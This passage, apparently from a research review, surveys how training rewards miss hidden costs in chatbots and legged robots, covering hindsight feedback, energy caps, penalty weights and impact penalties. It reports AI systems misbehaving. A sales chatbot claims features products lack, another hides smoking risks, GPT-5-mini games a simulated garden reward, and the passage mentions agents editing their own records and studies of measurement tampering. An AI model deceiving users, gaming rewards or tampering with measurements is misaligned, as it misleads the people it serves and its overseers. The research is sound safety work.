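| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

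With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought a product without the feature they needed, because that is the only result that counts as negative. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, showed the same pattern: immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the real benefit, and hindsight feedback improved the benefit.

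Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, this time using chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Each person shopped with one of them, using prepared questions and answers. They rated the service twice, first after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
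|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen little difference between the two chatbots. The purchases were imaginary, and people may judge more carefully when they spend their own money. Still, the difference in real benefit is large, and the training used no human ratings. In a separate check, the 70B model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten shopping scenarios.

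### Outcomes that are wrong or incomplete

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in simulated outcomes don't reward the chatbot for lying, as long as the errors don't depend on what it told the customer. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 point of satisfaction and an unsuitable one −1, and the simulator reverses these scores 20% of the time. On average, the suitable product then scores 0.6 and the unsuitable one −0.6. The gap is smaller, but honest advice still scores higher. The results with the 7B simulator support this, since it was less accurate but using it lost only 0.06 of the real benefit.

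The argument fails if the simulator treats the chatbot's claims as fact. If the chatbot falsely claimed 8K resolution, a simulator that read the conversation and accepted the claim would report a happy customer. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

Systematic errors in the simulator can also teach bad behaviour. Each feature in the simulated shop is present, absent or unspecified. A simulator that treated every unspecified feature as present would reward a chatbot for recommending products with incomplete descriptions. A simulator that left out a television's electricity use would leave that cost hidden. Shops with complete feature lists are easy to simulate, but much real advice is harder to check.

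The amount of hindsight matters too. Liang and colleagues compare partial hindsight, where the judge learns only some of what happened, with full hindsight. In one example conversation, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot, trained with partial hindsight, says that only the $950 one does. The customer buys it, for a real benefit of 770/950, or 0.81. If the customer later learns only that the racks are adjustable, the advice will seem perfect, because they won't realise they overpaid unless they also learn about the cheaper dishwasher. In the main test, full hindsight brought satisfaction and real benefit closer together than partial hindsight did.

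The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the events it leaves out can change a comparison. Let γ be the weight of each step relative to the one before, and R the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. If the judge sees N steps of the outcome, later steps can change the difference between two behaviours by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

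With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 9 points if the judge sees no future steps and 0.05 points if the judge sees 50. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 points with no future steps and 60 with 50. Hindsight therefore works well for costs that show up soon, but a cost that builds up over years needs a very long simulation.

A short simulation can even reward harm. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users ask whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and give better ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. Users gave these ratings after experiencing only the first outcome of their decision. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic, though many harmful habits start with a pleasant experience.

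### Comparing robots by their numbers

Robots already record much of what their videos don't show. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives these records to a language model, GPT-5-mini, and asks it which of two robots walked better. The model receives numbers from six evenly spaced moments in each recording, but no video. The recordings are of a simulated Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the overheating tests.

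The judge answers three separate questions about each pair:

- Which robot followed its commanded speed more closely? The judge sees the actual and commanded speeds and which feet were on the ground.
- Which was more stable? It sees the height of the body, its vertical speed and how fast it rolled and pitched.
- Which moved more smoothly? It sees how much the motor commands changed and how often the robot stumbled.

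The researchers fit a score to each set of answers and trained the robot on a weighted sum of the three scores. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, robots trained this way followed commands about as well as robots trained on a reward written by experts, and better on some terrains.

Asking separate questions made the judge more accurate. Chen and colleagues compared its answers with the expert reward on 100 pairs. When they asked for a single overall verdict, it agreed with the full reward 63% of the time. When they asked about each quality separately, several times each, it agreed with the matching part of the reward 88% of the time on speed, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. Smoothness was probably easiest because the program had already added up the changes in the motor commands, so the judge mostly had to compare two totals.

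None of the three questions gives the judge torque, power or temperature. The expert reward includes a small penalty on squared torque, but Chen and colleagues report only how well the robots followed commands and held their posture, so their results don't show whether their robots used more energy or ran hotter than the expert-trained ones. The stability question asks for a body height close to 34 cm, which might happen to discourage the crouch that overheated the Go2's motors.

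Torque would be easy to add as a fourth question. The judge would need a total for the whole recording, because six readings can miss a short burst of high torque. If the readings are a fifth of the recording apart, they will miss about three in four bursts that last a twentieth of the recording.

A harder problem is how much torque should count compared with speed. In MAPL, Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of leaving them to the judge. They used 1.5 for speed, 1 for stability and either 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain.

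### What people do with the figures

Human raters seem willing to consider such figures. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans between tables. The participants said they would consider power use and contact force if they had the information. But one couldn't judge the arm's power use without knowing which joints needed the most power. Others found it hard to say how much the length of the arm's path should matter, because they didn't know what length was normal.

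Lyu and colleagues designed a labelling website that picks the measurement furthest from average for each video and shows where it falls among all the recordings. It also has buttons that jump to important moments, such as a collision. They then asked 42 other people to compare 105 pairs of videos each, half of them with the new website and half with a plain one.

When the website repeated a pair, people using the new version made the same choice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the plain version. They also took longer, 31 minutes instead of 22. The new version changed several things at once, including the order of the videos and the messages of encouragement, so the measurements may not explain the improvement. People could also have been consistent without giving power use any weight. The website estimates power use by adding up how far the joints turned, so it misses the effort of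 pushing against a stuck drawer.

A more controlled experiment shows that displaying a number can change votes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a map, then had them compare pairs of routes. One group saw how many points each route had earned, a second saw how far each fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw only the routes. Nobody told the players to use the numbers, but both displays shifted their choices significantly towards the routes that the numbers favoured.

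The routes can rank differently on the two numbers, so the designer's choice of what to display can affect which route wins. The players also had an advantage over people who rate robots, because they knew what a point was worth. A figure for squared torque would mean nothing to most people, and they might ignore it or give it far too much weight.

Training could help raters interpret a figure, but the benefit may not carry over to other tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught other players to calculate one of the two numbers and use it to choose, which worked well in the same game. In a different game with new rules, players who had learned to count points still did so more than untrained players, but those who had learned to compare a route with the best possible play did not use that method more than untrained players. The researchers suspect that the second group was tired from learning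 a complicated rule and then a new game.

People can still judge by appearance when they are shown a number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it, as a guide for close calls. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other robot looked clumsy or took an indirect route. They may have been right, since a written reward can miss things that people care about. But raters could also disregard a torque figure if the robot that strained its motors looked more graceful.

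Another approach lets raters decide what to judge. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two videos of a robot side by side and choose the better one on each criterion. For some tasks, they write the criteria themselves. As the robot improves, these criteria shift towards whatever it still gets wrong. This helps with visible faults, but a rater who wrote "low motor strain" as a criterion would have only the video to judge it by.

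### Looking harder at the same video

A video could contain more information about force than people notice, and an AI judge might be able to extract it. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) looked for this information in 13 AI models that process images or video. Some recognise what is in a scene, some generate video and some control robots. None had been trained on force measurements.

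The researchers used two video collections with force readings recorded at the same time. In one, Hoi!, people open drawers, doors and cabinets with a gripper that measures force. In the other, RH20T, people remotely control robots in more than 140 kinds of task.

A model turns each small patch of a video frame into a long list of numbers. Tristram and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained only a simple readout on these numbers. The readout calculates one weighted sum for each patch and takes the highest as its estimate of the force. If a readout this simple predicts force well, the numbers must already represent force almost explicitly.

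Most models could detect when the gripper was touching something. On RH20T, the best readout scored a moment of contact higher than a moment without contact about 76% of the time. But a guess based only on the average force for that kind of task, with no video, reached 68%.

The readouts were much worse at estimating how hard the gripper pushed or pulled. Tristram and colleagues measured this with

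R² = 1 − (squared error of the estimate) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect estimate scores 1, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. The best result was 0.17, for the model V-JEPA 2.1 on the Hoi! videos filmed from the gripper, so its typical error was only 9% smaller than from always guessing the average. On the same interactions filmed from the human's viewpoint, all the models scored below zero. They did worst on strong forces, which matter most for damage. On the strongest tenth of forces in Hoi!, even the best readouts were wrong by more than 6 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 grams.

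Training on measured force helped, whereas larger models did no better and training on robot videos didn't reliably improve results. After Tristram and colleagues trained V-JEPA further on the RH20T force readings, its R² on that collection rose from 0.10 to 0.23, and the correlation between estimated and real force during each contact rose from 0.19 to 0.33. With a new readout, the trained model also tracked changes in force better in the Hoi! gripper videos, where the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.52, but its estimates of the amount of force there didn't clearly improve.

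These results suggest that an AI judge may not reward a gentle grip if it sees only video. It could probably notice contact, but might then choose by appearance. Better images can solve other problems. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o judging only the final image of each robot's attempt. When they drew the path of the robot's hand onto that image, the judge's accuracy rose by about 15–20%. The line shows whether the hand took a detour, but not how hard it pressed.

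A second opinion wouldn't necessarily help with force either. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had an image model label most pairs of robot clips and sent some of the uncertain pairs to a person or a stronger AI model. This reduced the number of labels needed from the person or stronger model by 50–80%. But both judges see the same images, so the second may be no better at judging force. The image model might also give a confident label for the wrong reason, such as a tidier final position, and the pair would then not be sent on.

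Tristram and colleagues didn't test human viewers, so their experiment doesn't show how well people can judge force from video. They cite research showing that people use an object's appearance to predict its weight and decide how hard to lift. That helps with a familiar suitcase, but not with a cabinet door that happens to be stuck, and a person watching a video can't feel the door resist. But viewers might notice cues that a simple readout misses, such as a bending handle or a slipping grip. Asking people to rank the force in the same videos would directly compare their judgments with the readout's.

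Even the best viewer would miss a force that leaves no trace in the video, as when two planted feet push against each other.

### Costs within reach and costs beyond it

Showing judges more works best when someone can predict or measure a problem and describe it in terms that matter to the judge. A rater can learn almost nothing from the temperature of a robot's motor during a short clip, but would easily understand "this robot will overheat after 35 minutes". Ségas and colleagues' heat model could supply that prediction. For a website, a developer could run an attack and show the rater the customer records it copied, or play a recording of what a screen reader says when it reaches an unlabelled box. In each case, a specialist has to suspect the problem first and build a test for it.

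This is much harder for a feed's effects on well-being, because nobody can reliably simulate what a feed does to someone over five years. Gear wear is also difficult, because few researchers have measured it in walking robots.

Votes are also a poor way to control side effects that are tiny in each case but large in total, such as the emissions from a chatbot's answers. Suppose a rater knows that one of two equally good answers causes slightly more emissions, a difference worth 0.001 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the cleaner answer wins 50.025% of the time. A developer would need about 16 million votes to distinguish that reliably from an even split. If the developer already has a figure for the emissions, a program can subtract the 0.001 points directly.

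## Putting measured costs into the objective

When developers can measure a cost, they can add it to the training objective alongside the learned reward, so raters don't have to notice it. The Go2's thermal reward, the penalties on chatbot tokens and the reward for passing security tests are examples. This approach has two standard forms, and both require someone to decide how much the cost matters.

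### A price or a limit

The simpler form puts a price on the cost:

objective = S − λ × c

Here S is the learned reward and c the measured cost. The penalty weight, λ, is the number of points of reward that the system loses for each unit of cost. The other form sets a limit, b:

maximise S while keeping the average of c at or below b

Suppose a four-legged robot has three gaits. Raters have watched clips of all three, and a meter has recorded the energy each one uses. The figures are invented, and λ is in points per 100 joules per metre. Training picks the gait with the highest total.

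| Gait | Learned reward | Energy (J/m) | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3.0 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brisk | 4.0 | 150 | 3.7 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Showy | 4.5 | 250 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The showy gait scores highest if λ is below 0.5, the brisk one if λ is between 0.5 and 2, and the gentle one if λ is above 2. If the developer instead caps the energy used on each trip, a cap of 250 or more allows the showy gait, one from 150 up to 250 leads to the brisk gait, and one from 100 up to 150 leads to the gentle gait. No gait meets a cap below 100.

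In practice, a training program usually enforces a cap by adjusting the penalty weight as it goes along:

new λ = max(0, λ + β × (c − b))

The weight λ rises while the cost is over the cap and falls while it is under, and β sets how fast. If the cap is 150 J/m and β is 0.4 per 100 J/m, a robot starting with λ at 0 learns the showy gait, which is 100 J/m over the cap, so λ rises to 0.4. The showy gait still scores highest, by 3.5 to 3.4, so λ rises again to 0.8. The brisk gait then scores highest, and because it uses exactly 150 J/m, λ stops changing.

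With a cap of 200, the weight would keep moving back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot would alternate between the showy and brisk gaits, averaging 200. Meeting the cap on average is good enough for an electricity bill, but a motor that can overheat on a single trip needs a limit on each trip.

### What a point of reward is worth

The penalty weight, λ, is hard to choose because reward has no natural scale. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of half a point between the showy and brisk gaits means 62% of raters prefer the showy one. If the same raters took more time over each clip and 73% chose the showy gait, the gap would grow to a full point. If the other gaps doubled too, λ would have to exceed 1 instead of 0.5 before the robot switched to the brisk gait, even though no rater had changed their mind about energy.

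The scale also affects the rest of training. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It concludes that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different systems.

A cap is easier to discuss because it has physical units. If the robot's battery holds 600 kilojoules, the three gaits take it 6, 4 and 2.4 kilometres. An owner who needs 4 kilometres can ask for a cap of 150 J/m without knowing anything about reward models. But a cap can also force a bad choice. Lowering it from 150 to 149 would rule out the brisk gait and reduce the reward by a full point. An owner who knew that might prefer to have the robot walk 20 metres less.

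Some developers choose the penalty weight by checking how it affects performance. In *Physical Imitation Learning*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated Go2 robots with springs at the joints that took over part of the motors' work. Their reward subtracts the cost of transport multiplied by a penalty weight, α. For each type of terrain, they trained the robot with a value of α and measured how closely it followed its commanded speed. They kept adjusting α as long as the error stayed within 0.01 metres per second of the original controller's error, which was about 0.1.

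This gave a weight of 2.0 on flat ground and 0.1 on the hardest terrain. The weight is lower on hard terrain because the robot can save less energy there before it starts to walk badly, not because energy matters less. In effect, Ma and colleagues set a limit on the loss of performance, and that limit determined the weight.

### An energy cap for a small humanoid

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared cost weights with cost caps on BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid robot. The reward was hand-written, so no raters were involved, but a learned reward could replace it in the same formulas.

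They first tried the ordinary method with nine energy penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. None worked well. The low weights hardly reduced energy use, and the high ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling.

The researchers then took energy out of the reward and capped it at 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts, for walking at 0.1 metres per second. A second cap limited how much the robot's responses differed between left and right. The program adjusted the weight on each cap during training. The printed update rule has its sign reversed, but the published curves show the weight correctly rising while energy is over the cap. The robot settled at about 60 joules and seldom fell, even when the researchers changed the speed of adjustment a hundredfold.

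On the real robot, they compared ten 10-second runs of each controller at similar speeds.

| Controller | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner using a physics model | 0.124 | 9.12 |
| Learned, energy as a penalty | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| Learned, energy as a cap | 0.122 | 1.75 |

On the real robot, the cap reduced motor power by 55% compared with the penalty. The reduction was only 30% in the training simulator, so part of the gap on hardware may come from how well each controller transferred to the real robot. The energy-capped robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, much like the Go2 that learned to avoid overheating.

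The advantage may come more from having a cap than from the moving weight. Huang and colleagues also tested a fixed weight applied only to energy above the cap. That version met both limits too, but took longer to train.

Huang and colleagues also had to search for the energy cap, trying 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules at about four hours per search. They judged that 60 best balanced energy and stability, a choice based on what the robot could manage rather than on what energy was worth to anyone. The robot walked unnaturally when energy was the only thing capped, but when they used five caps, including limits on foot movement and self-collision, it fell sooner and never satisfied the self-collision limit.

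### Priorities that the operator sets

Another approach is to choose the weights once the robot is in use. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained a single Go2 controller that takes three priorities as input: following commands, keeping the body stable and saving effort. The priorities add up to 1. Each practice run used a random set of priorities, none below 0.1, so the controller learned to walk under many different trade-offs. Rewards for basic requirements such as regular footfalls stayed fixed, because an operator has no reason to turn them down.

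The test on the real robot compared a balanced setting with one that gave efficiency 0.8 of the weight. Each figure is the average of five trials.

| Test | Energy, balanced (J/m) | Energy, efficient (J/m) | Change | Position error, balanced (m) | Position error, efficient (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 124.6 | 102.3 | −17.9% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Fast | 180.5 | 125.7 | −30.4% | 1.59 | 1.64 |
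| Slow | 129.6 | 114.9 | −11.3% | 0.88 | 1.24 |

The 17.9% reduction is the most reliable of the three, because only the recorded test gave the robot identical commands under both settings. Saving energy increased the position error in every test. Compared with the balanced setting, putting 0.8 of the weight on following commands reduced the position error by 24–39% and raised energy per metre by 13–60%.

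The efficiency reward penalises squared torque, squared joint acceleration and abrupt changes in the motor commands, rather than energy use itself. These quantities usually rise with energy use, and on this robot they did so closely enough to serve as a proxy.

Someone still has to choose the priorities, but an operator can now see what each choice does and change it when the battery runs low. But as Mousa and colleagues acknowledge, a weighted sum can't select every good compromise. Suppose the brisk gait in the earlier example had a learned reward of only 3.2. The showy gait would win at any weight below 1 and the gentle gait at any weight above 1, so no weight would select the brisk one, although a cap of 150 J/m on each trip still would.

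### Readings that improve for the wrong reason

Once a meter is part of the objective, training will find any way of improving the reading, including ways that save nothing. Cost of transport divides energy by distance, so a robot can lower it by walking further. Suppose a robot has to reach a point 10 metres away across rubble. The direct route takes 2,000 joules, and a 16-metre detour over smooth floor takes 2,400. Ma and colleagues' simulated robot weighs 15 kg, or about 147 newtons, which gives these figures:

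| Route | Energy (J) | Cost of transport, by distance walked | Cost of transport, by progress towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 10 m | 2,000 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Detour, 16 m | 2,400 | 1.02 | 1.63 |

The detour uses 25% less energy per metre walked but 20% more energy in total. Ma and colleagues anticipated that a robot might steer around obstacles in this way, so their formula counts only the part of the robot's speed in the commanded direction. A detour that reduced total energy would still score better than the direct route.

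They also expected the energy penalty to encourage crawling on flat ground. In this case the energy measurement would be correct, since crawling does save energy. But nobody wants a robot that crawls, so they added a penalty for lowering the body below its normal standing height of 34 cm.

A measurement can also leave out part of the cost. Ma and colleagues report that on flat ground the springs cut the motors' power by 95%, from 21.7 watts to 1.1. Their figures include only the mechanical power the motors deliver, not friction or heat in the windings. The real Go2 that Ségas and colleagues measured used 44 watts when idle, so saving about 20 watts of mechanical power would extend its battery life by much less than the 95% figure suggests. Huang and colleagues' energy cap has the same limitation.

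### Work that nobody measures

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone trained robots this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even when an employer could measure and reward part of the work, because pay also directs workers' attention. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more but neglect quality, and if the factory checks quality too, they may take worse care of the machines.

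Their model of a building contractor shows how this can make a bonus useless. The contractor divides time between careful work, which the homeowner can't measure, and finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can. Suppose the contractor is happy to work up to 8 hours a day without a bonus, and the value of the job is the hours of care multiplied by the hours spent on the schedule. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how to divide the time and agrees to spend 4 hours on each, for a value of 16. With a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor might work 10 hours but would spend them all on the schedule, so the value would be zero.

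Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract of this kind has no bonus at all. In less extreme cases, a weaker bonus is best. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is

reward = value of the measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If an hour of production is worth $30 but takes half an hour from maintenance worth $40 an hour, the employer loses $20 of maintenance and should pay $10 for the hour of production. If production made maintenance easier, the best rate would be above $30.

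The model doesn't carry over directly to AI systems, which don't get tired or lose interest in a task, but the effect of competition does. A penalty on metered energy is likely to help with unmetered heat if the robot lowers both by standing straighter, but likely to do harm if the robot saves energy by loading a single joint.

Competition of this kind may explain a result from language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on a learned reward minus a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Part of the reason may be that caveats take up tokens.

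The paper also proves that a developer can't detect such a shift by testing the corrected reward on a fixed collection of old answers, even if the developer knows the true value of every answer in it. The shift appears only in what the newly trained model writes. A developer who adds one penalty therefore has to measure other qualities again after training.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest using rules where measurement fails. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during work hours, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell, but a bureaucrat on a fixed salary needs stricter limits. A robot's maker can similarly limit torque in the motor electronics, so that the limit holds whatever torque the learned controller commands.

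### When the system can influence the sensor

When a robot takes a detour, its energy reading stays accurate, but a more capable system could falsify the reading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. Adding more sensors doesn't solve this if the system can influence all of them.

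"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four sets of text examples for testing ways to detect when an AI has manipulated measurements to make a result look good. In one set, short computer programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault that contains a diamond, and three checks report whether the diamond still seems to be there. Some of the programs are simple enough that people can be sure the checks are right. In the rest, all three checks are positive half of the time, and in a fifth of those cases the diamond is gone.

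A detector has to separate real successes from fake ones without labels for the harder cases. If it is trained on the simple cases, where the checks always agree with the truth, it may learn to predict the checks instead of whether the success is real. Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. They wrote the fake successes into the data themselves, so the results don't show how often a trained system would tamper, or how well a detector would work against one that did.

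In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in a small simulated garden. An agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one square makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average of 13.3 points of visible reward, but only 3.4 on a hidden score that counts tomatoes it actually watered. The two scores were equal for Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

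The goal wasn't in the instructions, so GPT-5-mini may not have recognized its behavior as wrong. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in other simulated worlds, the gap between visible and hidden reward grew. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding behavior early, but they stopped exploring before they found the safe one.

Whether a system has a reason to tamper depends partly on how it evaluates its plans. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises earlier theory on this. An agent gains from changing how its reward is calculated if it judges a future by the reward it will receive there, but not if it judges that future by its present goals, because a changed reward wouldn't serve them. This helps only if developers can build agents that judge futures by their present goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whatever led to a high reading, whether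 or not the reading was true.

The risk also depends on whether the system can alter the measurement. A robot in a simulator can't change the program that calculates its torque, but a software agent may be able to edit its own records, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do. It is much harder for such an agent to influence a smart plug that another computer reads.

### Side effects that nobody listed

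All these methods require someone to think of the cost first. That would be unnecessary if a system could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, any improvement in the proxy would then be a real improvement. In their recommender example, however, this restriction would keep the feed that started with 2 points each of revenue and quality at a total of 17.56, short of the best possible 20. That feed had already used up the shared limit, so it couldn't improve without giving up some diversity or well-being.

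In practice, nobody can list everything that should stay the same. Researchers have therefore proposed general impact penalties, which compare the state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the system had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures impact by the options that an action removes:

penalty = λ × average over all states x of max(0, R₀(x) − R(x))

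R(x) is how easily the agent can still reach state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). R₀(x) is how easily it could have reached x from the baseline.

Suppose a cleaning robot can stand in four places in a room with a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. Ignoring travel time, the robot can reach all eight while the vase is whole, but only four once it breaks the vase. The average loss of reachability across the eight states is 4/8 = 0.5, so with λ = 2 the robot loses one point. The penalty is the same however the robot breaks the vase, even if no designer thought of the method.

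The choice of baseline can defeat the penalty. Imagine a self-driving car approaching a bend. If "doing nothing" means leaving the steering wheel alone, the baseline car goes straight through a fence. A car that drives through the same fence causes no more damage than the baseline, so it receives no penalty. The 2018 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests a better baseline, such as following the road. But that baseline works only for driving, and every other task would need its own.

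The formula also treats all states as equally important. The paper suggests giving some states more weight, but then someone must again choose the weights. Its method compares every pair of states, which is possible for a small simulated room but not for a city.

Impact penalties are also a poor fit for many of the costs that raters miss. A robot with a hot motor or an empty battery keeps nearly all of its long-term options, so its penalty is very small. The penalty would count a worn gear, but only if the simulator tracked the gear's condition.
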